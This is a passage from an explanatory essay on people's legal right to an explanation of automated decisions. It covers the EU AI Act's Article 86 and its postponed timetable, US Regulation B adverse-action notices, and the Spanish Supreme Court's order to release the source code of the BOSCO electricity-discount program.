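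The AI Act also excludes some simple components. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The bank could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover the fraud score that led its tree to refuse the applicant. The Act's introductory text also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have been outside the Act for that reason, even though the recipients badly needed an explanation. The GDPR does not distinguish between trained models and hand-written rules.

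Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An article on the AlgoSoc site argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but Article 86 could matter more where a person makes the decision with a model's help, since the GDPR right often does not cover those decisions. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for the Article 86 right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

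It is unclear when people can start to use the right to an explanation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| General date, which covers Article 86 because nothing postpones it | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and duties for the high-risk systems that Article 86 refers to | 2 December 2027 |
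| The same rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so read literally, Article 86 has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems do not apply until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether an applicant refused by a bank can use Article 86 before then. The applicant could argue that the Act already lists the high-risk systems and that nothing else is needed, while the bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet.

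Even if the applicant is right, the EU has postponed the duties that would help a bank to answer, including suppliers' duty to give their customers enough information to interpret a system's output. It did so partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

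### Specific reasons in American lending

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the federal rules under it, Regulation B, have for decades entitled applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender may not simply say that the applicant scored too low or that the refusal followed internal policy. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

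This duty applies to the lender's decision, whatever kind of model produced it. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders that they could not excuse a vague notice by saying their algorithm was too complex to understand. A 2023 circular warned them against choosing the closest reason on the agency's sample form if it was not the actual reason. The Bureau can withdraw these circulars, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

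The notices are short, so they are easy to read but limited in what they can explain. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It allows a lender to name a factor without saying how it affected the decision, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Nair and colleagues noted that a lender may also struggle to identify the main reasons if the inputs to its model interact.

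An accurate notice can also mislead an applicant about what to change. Because the bank's tree never reached the credit score, its notice could list the recent move and the phone number but omit the missed payments. The CJEU's suggestion, to explain how different data would change the result, would guide applicants better, provided that it is applied to the whole system.

### The source code of a benefits program

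In Spain, people on low incomes and some other groups can get a discount on their electricity bills, and suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies. In September 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code, rather than the reasons for one decision.

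Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received one document describing what the program does and how, and another listing applicants' possible situations and how the program should respond to each. Civio went to court for the code and lost twice. On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered its release in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. The court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities.

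The government had serious arguments against releasing BOSCO's code. The program connects to tax and social security records and handles information about disability and victims of gender violence. A government technology official told the first court that attackers could study the code to find unknown weaknesses and use them to reach the connected databases. The state also claimed copyright in the program. The first court added that the two documents already released showed how BOSCO worked. It reasoned that an official body made each decision, that the published rules determined whether the decision was lawful regardless of what the program did, and that a refused applicant could appeal.

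Civio answered that the regulations gave no official a role in deciding whether someone qualified, so the program, BOSCO, made the decision. It argued that the programmers had translated the law into code, and that this code had become the rule applied to each applicant. BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require, and Civio wanted to check for other errors. As a fallback, it asked for only the lines of code that make the decision, to compare them with the conditions in the law.

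That fallback would have addressed much of the security concern, because an outsider can check the eligibility rules without seeing how the program logs in to the tax database. The argument about appeals is weaker. A widow can appeal only if she suspects the refusal is wrong, and even if she wins, the program may keep refusing other widows, as Robodebt continued after successful appeals.

People can find some errors without the code, as Civio did with BOSCO. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that Civio revealed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019, six years before the ruling. But a specification describes what a program should do, and people need the program or its results to check whether it does so.

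### Who can use the code and who needs reasons

The CJEU ruled that handing over an algorithm was not a sufficient explanation. Seven months later, the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over a program. The rulings are compatible because CK, in the first case, wanted to contest one refusal, while Civio, in the second, wanted to check a program that decides for everyone.

| Who is asking | What they want to find out | Use of plain-language reasons | Use of source code |
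|---|---|---|---|
| A widow refused the discount | Why, and whether to appeal | High, if the reasons are true | Low, unless someone reads it for her |
| A group like Civio | Whether the program follows the law for everyone | Low, because each answer covers one case | High |
| A judge hearing an appeal | Whether this refusal was lawful | A starting point | Can show whether the stated reasons match the program |

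Publishing an agency's code and giving applicants reasons for its decisions are more useful together than separately. A watchdog can use the reasons given to many applicants to decide which parts of the code to examine, and someone who has the code can test whether those reasons are true. Without the code, applicants would have to trust the agency's reasons, but the code alone would leave most of them no better informed.

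The code also describes only one component of the system. If a tax record wrongly lists an applicant's income, BOSCO can apply the law correctly and still refuse them. Explaining that refusal requires the code, the applicant's data and someone who can trace where the data came from.

### After the ruling

An organisation might not do what a court ruling requires. After Dun & Bradstreet lost in 2019, it gave CK no further information. She asked the city authorities in Vienna to enforce the decision, but they refused on the grounds that the company had already done enough. The CJEU ruled more than five years after that first decision, and its ruling did not end the dispute. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

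Civio waited seven years for its ruling. It had asked for the code in use in 2018, and the government may have changed the program many times since. Few people would pursue a dispute that long over a phone contract or a discount on their electricity bill, so the cases that reach the highest courts come from unusually persistent people and groups.

Judgments also don't show how many companies explain their decisions properly when nobody sues them. A data protection authority could find out by asking a random sample of refused applicants to request explanations. It could then use its legal powers to obtain the models, change each applicant's data as the explanation described, and see whether the model then approves the application.
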